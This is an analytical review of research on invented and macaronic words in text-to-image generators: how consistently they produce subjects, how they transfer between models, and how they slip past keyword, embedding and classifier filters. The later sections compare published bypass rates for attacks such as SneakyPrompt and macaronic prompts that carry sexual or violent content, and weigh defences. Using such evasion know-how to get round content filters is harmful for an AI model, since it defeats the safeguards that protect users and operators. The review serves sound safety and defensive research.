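These words can be hard to distinguish from macaronic words. "Beaussoncour" begins with the French word for beautiful and ends with the one for courtyard, but both are common in French place names, so they suggest France rather than their own meanings. An invented word can also resemble a particular English word by accident. Alper and Averbuch-Elor found that some of their nonsense words, which were meant to sound spiky or round, produced pictures of what a similar English word names.

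The place names are the most convincing of the three, because it is hard to see why a model would draw three different countries for random letters. The mock Latin is weaker evidence. Midjourney's default images are full of birds, trees and flowers, so it isn't very surprising that an unfamiliar word produces some living thing. Millière would have needed to show that DALL-E 2 draws fewer organisms for nonsense that doesn't look like Latin.

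Fraser's study provides part of that comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its words built from English sound clusters are evocative words, though the study doesn't call them that. The 24 words ending in "-us" had an average consistency score of 0.445, compared with 0.209 for random pronounceable strings. With only 24 words, that average has a standard error of about 0.06, but the gap is still too large to be noise. A Latin ending seems to make the pictures more alike. But the score measures only how alike the pictures are, so a word that consistently produced machines could score as high as one that consistently produced living things.

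Fraser also shows that whoever makes up a word has little control over what the image depicts. Of three words that received perfect scores and passed a check for real words, "snudgeoid" produced humanoid robots, "crashax" produced dune buggies, and "broomix" produced a character in the style of French and Belgian comics. Fraser explains the robots partly by the opening "sn-", as in "snick" and "snap". But the study's list of sound clusters links "sn-" to the meanings nasal, sneaky and quick, and nobody would have predicted a robot from those. The ending "-oid", as in "android", is a better explanation.

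The check for real words was also inconsistent. Fraser disqualified "crashor" because it contains "crash" and "groomus" because it contains "groom", yet kept "crashax" and "broomix". Applying the stricter standard to every word would leave only "snudgeoid".

Even an ending with an obvious source doesn't reliably produce coherent pictures. The 25 words ending in "-ix" had the lowest average score of all eight endings, at 0.295, although Fraser calls "-ix" arguably the strongest single cluster and traces the comic style of "broomix" to the names in the *Asterix* books.

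Millière admits that there is no principled way to design an evocative word for a given subject. The method depends on groups of things whose names look alike, and most things don't have such names. No ending suggests cliffs or rabbits, for example. Beetles, orchids and whales all have names with Latin endings, so these endings can suggest a living thing but not which kind.

To get more control, Millière put pieces of English words into the mock Latin. "Watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals, "cutiosus adorablensis" cute mammals, and "scariosus ferocianensis" scorpions and other creatures that people find creepy. "Flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects, although its English parts would fit birds and bats equally well. The mixed forms narrow the subject to a type of animal, but less precisely than a macaronic word for lizards or butterflies does. They also hide the subject much less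 well, since anyone who reads English can see "fly" and "wing" in the prompt.

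## Do the same words work in other and newer models?

Some invented words produce the same subject in several image generators, while others work in only one. Millière made the first comparison in August 2022, when he tried his words in both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini. Despite its name, DALL-E mini differs greatly from DALL-E 2. It isn't a diffusion model, it was trained on different data, and its tokenizer may split words differently.

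| Word | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | Birds | Houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Lizards | Houses |
| Beaussoncour | A historic French town | People in the style of 17th-century French portraits |

Millière reports that many macaronic words worked in both models, but he gives no count. The two butterfly words are very similar, yet DALL-E mini produced mushrooms instead of butterflies for one of them. Compared with the other, that word has its pieces in a different order, one fewer letter of "mariposa", and an extra "pap" from the French "papillon".

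Millière suggests that the houses might not be complete failures, because DALL-E mini may have drawn French-looking buildings in response to French-looking strings. The "Beaussoncour" images fit this idea, since they kept the French theme but did not show the town. But DALL-E mini could also tend to draw houses for any unfamiliar string. Testing invented words that look Polish or Turkish would help settle this.

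DALL-E mini, later renamed Craiyon, also had a famous nonsense word, "crungus". In 2022 the comedian Guy Kelly found that it repeatedly produced a monstrous, hairy humanoid. Fraser writes that the creature was consistent across different models and platforms, but gives no data. "Crungus" was one of the four known words in Fraser's Stable Diffusion 1.5 study, and the published averages imply that its consistency score was 0.31, 0.50 or 0.88. Even the lowest of these wouldn't rule out a stable creature, because the study included many similar-sounding words, which would have lowered the score if they produced similar monsters. Craiyon reportedly stopped drawing the same creature after a new version came out in 2023.

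### Are larger models more susceptible?

Millière guessed that larger models with more training data might respond more readily to macaronic words, because they learn stronger links between pictures and word fragments from several languages. His evidence was that some words worked in DALL-E 2 but failed in DALL-E mini, while the reverse didn't seem to happen.

The way he chose the words could explain this, since he seems to have built most of them for DALL-E 2. Suppose someone invents 100 words, and each model independently draws the right thing for half of them. If that person keeps only the 50 words that work in DALL-E 2, about 25 of them will fail in DALL-E mini, but none will work in DALL-E mini and fail in DALL-E 2. A fair comparison would settle the list of words before trying them in either model.

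Later evidence is mixed. Ye and colleagues tested macaronic words with content that image services prohibit, and report that the words still often worked in DALL-E 3 and the Chinese service Doubao. This suggests newer models are still susceptible, but not that they are more susceptible than older ones.

*MMDT* (2025), a benchmark for the safety and reliability of models that handle text and images, gives contrary evidence. It tests whether models draw the right thing when given prompts that search programs altered to mislead a different image model. DALL-E 3 was more robust than DALL-E 2, but part of its lead came from being much more accurate on ordinary prompts, at about 81%. On prompts from one of the two search methods, its accuracy was only about 59%. Because these prompts were tuned to one model, they may be less likely to work in others than a word like "coniglapkaninc", which contains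 large pieces of real words for rabbit.

How well a macaronic word works probably depends less on a model's size than on how well the model handles the languages the word comes from. That ability depends partly on how strictly the developers filtered the captions by language. A small model trained on captions in many languages could respond better than a large one trained only on English. Testing Millière's guess directly would require trying the same words in several sizes of one model, all trained on the same data. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

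### Strings found by a search program

*Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated search for a hidden vocabulary. The search finds "universal semantic triggers", which are meaningless sequences of a few tokens that push the picture towards a chosen theme, such as snow, whatever the rest of the prompt describes. It needs access only to the text encoder and excludes words obviously connected to the theme.

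The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts about people. To measure a trigger's effect, the researchers used CLIP to compare each picture with a sentence describing the theme. If S is the cosine similarity between the two, the score is

(S with trigger − S with plain prompt) / (S with the theme in words − S with plain prompt)

A score of 0 means that the trigger had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it worked as well as naming the theme in English. These are the results for the two harmless themes:

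| Theme | Four random tokens | Two-token trigger | Three-token trigger | Four-token trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil painting | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| Snowy weather | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Both the search and the score relied on CLIP, so a trigger could raise the score without making the picture look snowier to a person. To check this, the researchers showed people pairs of pictures and asked which had more of the theme. A picture got one point for being chosen and half a point for a tie. Over 100 pictures, the four-token snow trigger got 90 points against the plain prompt, compared with 94 for the English words and 50 for random tokens. The triggers also worked when moved elsewhere in the prompt, though they usually had less effect at the end.

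Zhai and colleagues then repeated the search on Stable Diffusion 2.1, on the larger SDXL, and on an older diffusion model whose text encoder was BERT, a language model, instead of CLIP. They found triggers for each model and printed example pictures, but gave no scores. So the search method worked with other encoders, but they didn't test whether a string found for one model works in another.

They did try existing strings in three versions of Midjourney, whose text encoder isn't public. Some worked, but one failed in version 5 and another rarely worked in version 6. These strings were meant to produce prohibited or sensitive content, so a filter may have caused some of the failures. A string for something harmless, such as snow, would have been more informative because companies don't block that kind of content.

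A string should carry over best between models that share a text encoder, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. SDXL combines that encoder with a second, so a string might keep part of its effect there. Stable Diffusion 2 uses a different version of CLIP, and versions can respond differently to invented words. When Kouwenhoven and colleagues examined which parts of an image most influenced two versions, one favoured round shapes whatever the label, while the other had no such general preference.

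Ordinary wording seems to carry over better between models. *ConceptMix++* (2025) reports that prompts automatically reworded for Stable Diffusion 3.5 helped DALL-E 3 about 85% as much as prompts reworded for DALL-E 3 itself. Prompts reworded for DALL-E 3 helped the other models less.

### Text encoders taken from language models

Many newer generators have replaced CLIP's text encoder, or added a language model to it. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) lists DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen as users of T5-XXL, a language model from Google. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, describe how the trend continued:

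| Generator | Text encoders |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5-XXL and two versions of CLIP |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | T5-XXL, plus the summary embedding from CLIP |
| FLUX.2 Klein-4B | Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba |

CLIP's text encoder reportedly has about 124 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), compared with about 11 billion for T5.

Another difference is that CLIP learned from captions, whereas T5 and Qwen3 learned from far more text. A fragment that is rare in captions would occur in many unrelated words in that text, so it should be a weaker clue to any one subject. Something similar happened with lookalike letters from other scripts, which had strong cultural associations in CLIP but largely lost them in an encoder trained on about a hundred languages. If the bird string works because of "apo" and "plo", it should work less well when the encoder is a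 language model.

Macaronic words could work better or worse in newer models. A language model trained on a lot of German and Spanish should recognize more of the pieces, but it may also be better at distinguishing "pajar" inside gibberish from a real mention of a bird. Words that only look like a Latin species name should be the most likely to keep working, since any model trained on many species names should learn their general look.

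*Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) makes it plausible that language models link invented words to meanings. GPT-4 made up words to fit given meanings, and Czech speakers, German speakers and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried to guess those meanings. The paper concludes that language models can produce words that suit a given meaning. This may not apply to text-to-image models, because a chatbot can reason about a word before guessing, whereas a text encoder only turns the word into numbers, and the image network may have learned nothing about numbers like those.

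Spingarn and colleagues studied which parts of the encoder's output the image network needs. They replaced each token's output with its average over unrelated sentences, which removes any influence from the rest of the prompt. One version averaged over all kinds of sentences containing the token. The other used only sentences where the token was part of the same word and in the same position as in the prompt. According to an automatic judge of the resulting pictures, the second version did about as well as the full output, even for prompts about counting or spatial relations. So these image networks mostly need information about which words the prompt contains and in what order.

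The same should apply to nonsense words. When a tokenizer splits a real word, such as "cube" into "cu" and "be", the encoder can treat the pieces as one word because they appeared together many times in its training data. The pieces of "uccoisegeljaros" never did, so the image network has to use whatever representation the encoder produces from them. The averages for single tokens were enough for many simple prompts, but that result may not extend to nonsense words. T5's tokenizer keeps about 68% of the words in one standard set of captions whole, so most of those tokens were complete words with clear meanings.

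The choice of test prompts is more direct evidence. The researchers left out prompts with misspellings or rare words because all three generators often failed on them, even with the normal encoder output. A model that often fails on misspelled English words is unlikely to do well with four mangled foreign ones. This is still an inference, because the researchers didn't test invented words.

OpenAI's recent generators may not have a separate text encoder. When OpenAI introduced image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, one of its sample pictures showed a whiteboard with a proposal for a single large network for text, pixels and sound. This is weak evidence of how the commercial system works, but if the real design is similar, there is no particular reason to expect strings tuned to CLIP to work in it.

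### Rewriting the prompt

In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrote the prompt before the image model received it, usually adding detail. In *Collection of Dall-E 3 prompting bugs, issues and tips*, a user on OpenAI's forum calls this step the "recaptioner" and says it mostly works well.

OpenAI's *Image generation*, the guide to its current models Sunburst and Flare, describes two ways to make images. A programmer can send a prompt to the Image API, or can have a language model call an image generation tool during a conversation. In the second case, the language model can change the prompt before the image is made.

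With a nonsense word, the language model could do several things:

- It could leave the word alone and add a setting, a style and lighting in English. The added words may then decide what the picture shows, just as real words made Midjourney's default images disappear.
- It could replace the word with a guess, such as "a colourful tropical bird". The picture would then show a bird even if the image model has no association with the string.
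- It could treat the word as a name or a slogan and ask for a picture with the word written on it.
- It could ask the user what the word means.

Consistent pictures are therefore weaker evidence about the image model than they were in 2022. If the language model interprets the nonsense word as "bird" every time, all ten pictures will show birds. To separate the language model's effect from the image model's, an experimenter would need to see the rewritten prompt, or at least compare results from the conversational route with results from the Image API. That comparison assumes that the company doesn't alter prompts sent to the API.

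Some systems now do more than rewrite the prompt. thehuman2ai's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with text generation and thinking* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a model that can search the web before drawing, make several candidate pictures and check the result against the prompt. If such a model searched for "Apoploe vesrreaitais", it could find articles explaining that the phrase produces birds.

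### Legible writing

The read-back method uses the garbled writing from a picture as a new prompt, so it needs a model that spells badly. DALL-E 3 sometimes still misspelled words. AI Weirdness published images it made of candy hearts with messages such as "le yas" and "dove tut", and of a cross-section of a fancy chocolate with every layer mislabelled.

Later models spell much better. According to the summary of the TechCrunch report, accurate text is the biggest improvement in ChatGPT Images 2.0. Artlist (2026), a company whose service includes OpenAI's image models, lists legible signs, packaging and infographics among those models' main strengths. Dense text still seems harder, since OpenAI says a higher complexity setting can help with it.

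If a model that spells well gives a picture of two farmers the subtitle "The carrots look good this year", typing that in as a prompt will produce carrots without revealing anything about a hidden vocabulary. Small print in a crowded picture may still be garbled, but it is likely to consist of near-misses of real words. Better spelling affects only the read-back method, which takes text from a generated image and uses it as a prompt. People can still build words from pieces of foreign words, invent Latin names or test random strings.

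### Tests in DALL-E 3 and later systems

There is one informal report of the read-back method in DALL-E 3, in a short, undated post that the software company Weaviate published when the model was new. The post discusses the paper by Daras and Dimakis. Its writer asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, "with english subtitles", and still got gibberish. The writer then typed in "cagama gur gerano" and got a fantasy creature, which they took to be the meaning of the words.

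This is very weak evidence. The post gives no counts and no comparison with other nonsense. The original prompt was about vegetables, so the creature doesn't match the scene. A language model might also suggest a fantasy creature for three unfamiliar words that sound like a name, and the post doesn't include the rewritten prompt.

Another forum post, *Collection of Dall-E 3 prompting tips, issues and bugs*, describes pictures in which DALL-E 3 seemed to lose track and filled the image with recurring elements such as hexagonal patterns. The author estimates this happened in 10% to 30% of pictures, depending on the prompt. Those prompts were meant to produce ordinary pictures, so they don't show how DALL-E 3 handled nonsense. However, the recurring elements suggest that DALL-E 3 had its own fallback patterns, which a test of invented words would need to account for.

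It may be too late to test DALL-E 3 properly this way, because OpenAI planned to shut it down on 12 May 2026, according to Tosea. There seems to be no published test of the bird string, Millière's words or anything similar on OpenAI's later image models. Fraser's words are also untested outside Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fraser lists SDXL, Flux, DALL-E 3 and T5 encoders as open questions and recommends trying "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix" in other models. Stable Diffusion 3 would be a good place to start, because one of its three encoders is the type of CLIP that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. An experimenter could switch off one encoder at a time to see which of them a word depends on.

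The published strings are no longer a reliable test for newer models, however. Since 2022, many web pages have discussed "Apoploe vesrreaitais", often next to pictures of birds, so a model trained on recent web data may draw birds for the string because it learned the connection from those pages. A better test would use strings that have never appeared online, with web search turned off.

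## Why do keyword and embedding filters miss nonsense words?

Companies that run image generators often filter prompts before making a picture. A filter may look for listed words, measure how close the prompt's embedding is to banned concepts, or use a classifier trained on labelled text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls such filters external safeguards because they work independently of the image model, so a company can add or replace one without retraining anything. The drawback is that the filter and the image model usually turn the same string into different numbers, so a nonsense word can have no effect on the filter and still make the image model draw birds.

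Commercial services publish little about their filters. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney appears to use a word list, and that DALL-E 3 combined word lists with a language model and a check on the finished image.

### Word lists

A word list blocks any prompt that contains a listed term. The list in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image safety, has 1,082 terms in 14 categories, and 840 of them are names of political figures, brands and cartoon characters. The other 11 categories have 20 to 34 terms each. Someone can list most of the relevant names, but people can describe other subjects with synonyms, misspellings and foreign words, and a list of 20 terms will miss most of these.

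Suppose a company bans images of birds and someone types Millière's "uccoisegeljaros". Its keyword list may contain "bird", "sparrow" and even "pájaro", but none of them occurs in that string. Adding fragments such as "gel" to the list would also block "angel" and "gelato".

Random letters would pass the word list just as easily, so a nonsense word's 100% bypass rate is unremarkable. Only the image that the model draws can show whether it treats the word as meaningful.

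### Distance from banned concepts

An embedding filter also has a list of banned concepts, but it checks for similarity instead of an exact match. In the simplest version, it computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and that of each banned concept, and blocks the prompt if any value is above a threshold. This works poorly with ordinary CLIP embeddings because every word in the prompt affects the result. When Liu and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings, those of safe and unsafe prompts were mixed together.

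Their filter, Latent Guard, adds a small trained network to the text encoder of the image model:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt and each banned concept into lists of numbers, one per token.
2. The added network gives more weight to the tokens that matter for the concept. With a ban on birds, "bird" would count for more than "fence" in "a bird on a fence".
3. The network condenses the prompt and the concept into one embedding each, and the filter blocks the prompt if their cosine similarity is above the threshold.

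During training, the filter learns to place a prompt close to the concept it contains and to place a similar prompt without that concept, such as "a cat on a fence", further away. Liu and colleagues used a language model to write such pairs for 578 harmful concepts. They tested the filter on 145 other concepts, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so guessing would be right half the time.

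| Filter | Prompt names the concept | Prompt uses a synonym | Prompt uses a string found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Language model as judge | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The safe prompts were the same in all three columns, so any drop in accuracy comes from the unsafe half. From the first column to the last, the share of unsafe prompts caught fell by about 80 percentage points for the word list (twice its drop in accuracy) and by about 10 for Latent Guard.

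This is a good result, but the test favors Latent Guard. A search program had tuned the strings to have the same embedding as the original prompt in the text encoder that Latent Guard uses. A handmade nonsense word may produce images of birds even if its embedding is not as close to that of "bird".

Latent Guard also depends on its list of concepts. When Liu and colleagues removed half of the list, the filter's accuracy on a separate set of prompts fell from 79.4% to 60.0%.

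### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not, rather than relying on a list. It then estimates the probability that a new prompt is unacceptable. Several of the studies below use the same free classifier, which its maker built by training DistilBERT, a small language model, further on Reddit posts. It blocks a prompt if the probability is above 0.5.

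Such a classifier can catch a request that contains no banned word, but it can also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the picture. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) give the example of a harmless prompt for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed, which scored 0.07. The same request in African American Vernacular English scored 0.69, high enough for the filter to block it, although they found that dialect had little effect on the image model itself. Evidently the score can change a lot while the picture stays much the same. Nonsense words can have the opposite effect, keeping the score low for a request that still produces a prohibited picture.

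The same study also shows how much gets past these filters without any trick. Kim and colleagues used 2,216 risky prompts and 2,400 harmless ones, all in standard American English:

| Filter | Risky prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | 72% | 16% |
| Latent Guard | 37% | 4% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 30% | 0.2% |

The risky prompts covered 14 categories of harm, and the filters probably weren't designed for all of them. It is hard to interpret a nonsense word's 80% pass rate against Latent Guard without knowing how often the plain English word would have passed.

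### Where the two readings diverge

*Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls the mismatch between the filter and the image model the "filter-generator discrepancy" and attributes it to differences in tokenizers, encoders and purposes.

The difference between a filter and an image model starts with the tokenizer. CLIP's tokenizer works on bytes, so it never needs an unknown marker, and every part of an odd spelling reaches the encoder. The tokenizers of BERT-type classifiers can replace a word with the unknown marker, which discards its spelling. More often, they split a string of ordinary letters into fragments, but these come from a different vocabulary and may not match CLIP's.

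The encoders also learned from different data. CLIP may have learned to link "plo" with birds from the captions of bird photographs, but a classifier trained on Reddit posts had no pictures to learn this from.

Finally, the classifier and the image model have different purposes. The classifier gives higher scores to prompts that resemble posts people labelled unacceptable. A new nonsense word appeared in none of those posts, so the score depends mostly on the rest of the prompt. The image model has no neutral response to an unfamiliar word, because it has to generate an image for every embedding.

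Latent Guard removes part of the mismatch by using the image model's own text encoder. But its added network learned only from ordinary prompts that name a concept outright, so it may give little weight to mangled Spanish even if the image network responds clearly to it.

### Cats, dogs and "mowwly"

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration. The researchers used a search program to replace words that a filter would block. They were studying harmful images but illustrated the results with a pretend ban on cats and dogs. In one example from the preprint, "The mowwly is on the cushion" made DALL-E 2 draw a cat. In another, "shksje" stood for a dog that ran around a park chasing a frisbee.

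Like the macaronic prompts about dogs, these examples are weak because the rest of the sentence hints at the animal. A playful animal chasing a frisbee in a park is nearly always a dog, and a cat is a fairly likely thing to find on a cushion.

The version published at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has different examples, which use real words as replacements. "Glucose" stands for a cat in "I couldn't resist petting the adorable little glucose", and "maintenance" stands for a dog in a sentence that mentions its wet nose and its owner. Here the context makes the meaning even easier to guess, but the examples show that the replacement doesn't have to be a nonsense word.

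According to the published caption, the filter in this demonstration was an altered version of Stable Diffusion's built-in check, which compares the finished picture with banned concepts. So the pictures of cats and dogs got past an image check. The nonsense words used to produce them would also have passed a word list, but the demonstration didn't test that.

### SneakyPrompt's rates

Yang and colleagues used 200 harmful prompts written by ChatGPT in their main experiment. Two of the filters they put in front of Stable Diffusion inspected only the text. They also tested DALL-E 2 with its own undisclosed filter.

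| Filter | Original prompts blocked | Bypass rate | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 94% | 78.84% | 19.7 |
| DALL-E 2's own filter | 100% | 57.15% | 24.5 |

The preprint and the published version report the same bypass rates but define them differently. The preprint counts the prompts that passed the filter and kept the blocked content in the picture, then divides by the total number of queries. The published version uses the share of altered prompts that passed the filter. The published definition fits the figures better, because with an average of 2.3 queries per prompt, dividing by queries could give the word list a rate of at most about 44%.

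Yang and colleagues concluded that larger filters are harder to get past. The table is consistent with this, since the classifier has 67 million parameters and the word list has none. But the evidence comes almost entirely from that one classifier. None of the other filters they placed in front of Stable Diffusion had more than 2.3 million parameters, and the search got past all of them at least 99% of the time.

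A prompt that passed a text filter once passed it every time, because the filter received the same input. Reused prompts passed checks on the finished picture only about 60% to 72% of the time, because a new seed produces a new picture. With DALL-E 2, reused prompts passed 100% of the time, which suggests that its filter at the time mainly inspected the text.

The classifier's average score fell from 0.976 for the original prompts to 0.482 for the altered ones, just below the blocking threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would have caught more of these prompts, but a new search could target scores below 0.4. The lower threshold would also block more harmless prompts, and in Kim and colleagues' test the classifier already blocked 16% of those at 0.5.

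It is harder to tell how well the pictures matched the original request. Their average cosine similarity to the original prompt was 0.267, just above the 0.26 minimum that the search required. Pictures made from the original prompt averaged 0.298. Yang and colleagues don't say what an unrelated picture would score.

Their other measure gives a better sense of scale. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, measures how much two collections of pictures differ, with lower values meaning that they are more alike. Compared with a large collection of real pictures of the blocked kind, the results were:

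| Pictures | FID |
|---|---|
| From the original prompts, with no filter | 113 |
| From altered prompts that passed the word list | 129 |
| From altered prompts that passed the classifier | 184 |
| From altered prompts that passed DALL-E 2's filter | 187 |
| Cats and dogs | 299 |

Getting past the word list removed very little of the content, but getting past the classifier moved the pictures more than a third of the way towards cats and dogs. The DALL-E 2 figure is harder to compare because its style may account for part of the difference. A classifier may therefore still weaken the content of the pictures even when someone gets past it.

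### MacPrompt's rates

Ye and colleagues tested their automatically assembled macaronic words against a word list, Latent Guard and the DistilBERT classifier. They defined the bypass rate as the share of altered prompts that passed the filter, regardless of what the image showed. For sexual content, the rate was 100% for the word list, 82% for Latent Guard and 70% for the classifier. For violent content, the rates were 100%, 80% and 98%, respectively.

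The 98% is probably due more to the classifier than to the macaronic words. The classifier was trained on Reddit posts that were presumably more often sexual than violent, and several methods that used no nonsense words also got violent prompts past it 94% of the time.

Liu and colleagues built Latent Guard on the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Ye and colleagues generated their pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different encoder. If Ye and colleagues used the published filter without retraining it, their Latent Guard figures don't reflect its main advantage, which is that it shares an encoder with the image model.

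### How little room a threshold has

Ye and colleagues also used CLIP embeddings to measure how similar the macaronic prompts were to the originals. They included their harmless prompts about dogs, cats, birds and cars, treating the object in each as banned content. The safe prompt is a comparison prompt without that content.

| Object | Macaronic prompt and original prompt | Macaronic prompt and safe prompt | Pictures from macaronic and original prompts |
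|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.922 | 0.951 | 0.860 |
| Cat | 0.900 | 0.932 | 0.807 |
| Bird | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.745 |
| Car | 0.935 | 0.942 | 0.734 |

In every row, the macaronic prompt was at least as close to the safe prompt as to the original prompt it was meant to replace. For dogs, a filter that blocked everything with a similarity of 0.92 or more to the original would catch roughly half of the macaronic prompts, if their scores were spread evenly around the average. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it could also block harmless prompts about the same scene, which share most of their words with the original and may well score around 0.9 too.

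The table doesn't give the similarity between the original and the safe prompt, which is needed to tell whether a threshold could work. The other two average similarities do set a lower limit on it. A similarity of 0.922 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees and one of 0.951 to about 18 degrees, so the original and the safe prompt can be at most about 41 degrees apart, which means a similarity of at least about 0.76. The threshold would have to fit between the actual value, which could be much higher, and 0.92. Individual prompts vary around these averages, so for them there may be no gap at all.

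Ye and colleagues also plotted embeddings of the four objects and of macaronic words for them, such as "nikchocahund" for a dog. The text embeddings of the real and invented words formed separate groups, while the embeddings of their pictures clustered together. The plot illustrates the mismatch, but reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can make small differences look large. It also doesn't show how well Latent Guard would perform, because Latent Guard's added network changes the distances between embeddings.

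### Ordinary rewording does about as well

The same study compared nonsense words with other methods, including DACA, PGJ and SurrogatePrompt, which use a language model or similar means to reword the request in ordinary language. The results limit what one can claim for nonsense words. The last two columns show how often unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced the content, according to automatic image classifiers.

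| Method | Content | Passed word list | Passed Latent Guard | Passed classifier | Content in first picture | Content in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaronic words | Sexual | 100% | 82% | 70% | 56% | 96% |
| DACA | Sexual | 94% | 98% | 72% | 18% | 40% |
| PGJ | Sexual | 96% | 98% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| SurrogatePrompt | Sexual | 100% | 94% | 76% | 30% | 52% |
| Macaronic words | Violent | 100% | 80% | 98% | 42% | 72% |
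| DACA | Violent | 78% | 80% | 94% | 60% | 85% |
| PGJ | Violent | 92% | 92% | 94% | 22% | 44% |
| SurrogatePrompt | Violent | 80% | 66% | 94% | 20% | 40% |

Averaged over the three filters and both kinds of content, the macaronic words passed 88% of the time. Among the three rewording methods, PGJ also passed 88% of the time, DACA 86% and SurrogatePrompt 85%. Most of the percentages are even numbers, which again suggests about 50 prompts for each kind of content, so two methods could differ by up to about 17 points on one filter by chance. These results don't suggest that nonsense passes filters more often than rewording in general, and all three rewording methods did better than the macaronic words against Latent Guard on sexual content.

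Common English words can also get past the classifier. When Yang and colleagues restricted their search to 10,000 of them, the bypass rate was 73.61%, only about five points lower than when they allowed nonsense words. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists made-up words as one of many attack methods, most of which replace whole words or rewrite whole sentences.

### Passing the filter is only half of it

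The macaronic words produced sexual content in the first picture 56% of the time, compared with 18% to 30% for the rewording methods. For violent content, DACA did better. A reworded prompt can pass the filter because it no longer clearly describes the blocked content, but then the image model may not draw that content either.

To get a blocked picture from a filtered system, a prompt has to both pass the filter and produce the blocked content. Ye and colleagues report these two rates separately. For sexual content, 70% of prompts passed the classifier and 56% produced the content in the first picture. If the two were independent, 39% of prompts would do both. Depending on the overlap, the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 56%. The low end is quite possible, because the classifier may catch the prompts most clearly linked to the content.

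Li and colleagues tested SneakyPrompt and PGJ, a rewording method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a DistilBERT filter in front of it, using 150 harmful prompts. SneakyPrompt's altered prompts passed the filter 33% of the time, and 13% produced a first image that an automatic judge flagged. For PGJ, the figures were 61% and 22%. With both methods, well over half of the prompts that passed the filter did not produce the blocked content on the first attempt.

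The 33% bypass rate is also much lower than the 79% that Yang and colleagues had reported for a classifier of this type. Both figures could be correct, because the two tests used different prompts and a bypass rate can depend heavily on the test.

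## What can catch nonsense prompts, and at what cost?

A company can try to catch a nonsense word by its spelling, by the numbers the text encoder produces from it, or by the picture that results. All of these checks also block some harmless requests, but the users affected differ from check to check.

### Looking words up in a dictionary

The simplest defence is to reject any prompt containing a word that no dictionary lists. Millière proposed checking prompts against a comprehensive vocabulary of many languages and expected this to stop all kinds of invented words. Yang and colleagues suggested a similar check, which they called naive, and wrote that no existing filter worked this way.

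A dictionary check would catch "uccoisegeljaros" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", but not a real word in an odd place, such as "glucose" used for a cat. Someone whose nonsense word fails the check can switch to common English words with little loss, since these got past Yang and colleagues' trained classifier almost as often as nonsense did.

Millière pointed out that the check would cause trouble for proper names and typing errors. If 1% of the words in harmless prompts are missing from the dictionary, a 20-word prompt has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing at least one. The true share could well be higher, because prompts often name particular towns, brands, fictional characters or artists. A company can add lists of names, but it can't list brands that don't exist yet or the characters in a user's unpublished novel.

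The burden on users also depends on their language. Finnish and Turkish build many forms of each noun by adding endings, and German speakers freely join nouns into new compounds, so a list of basic forms would reject a lot of correct text. Users of languages with small or no digital dictionaries would be worst affected. Adding more languages helps these users but also lets through more nonsense that happens to match a real word, as might happen with Fraser's random strings "gopis" and "coxen".

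### Measuring how unlikely the text is

A language model can judge whether text looks normal without a fixed word list. It estimates the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability of the first one. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

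Suppose a prompt has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their inverses multiply to 256, and the fourth root is 4. If a nonsense word replaces the last token, and the tokenizer splits it into three pieces that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the prompt has six tokens. The inverses then multiply to 64 × 10¹², and the sixth root is 200.

That jump is easy to detect, but perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a prompt, so a long prompt can make the jump hard to detect. If the same three pieces follow 27 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, the perplexity is only about 9.

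In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity and ran a gibberish detector, a classifier trained to recognize meaningless text. The detector flagged 100% of a set of prompts made by a search program, which had an average perplexity of 4,736, but it also flagged 51% of the reference prompts, which averaged 505.

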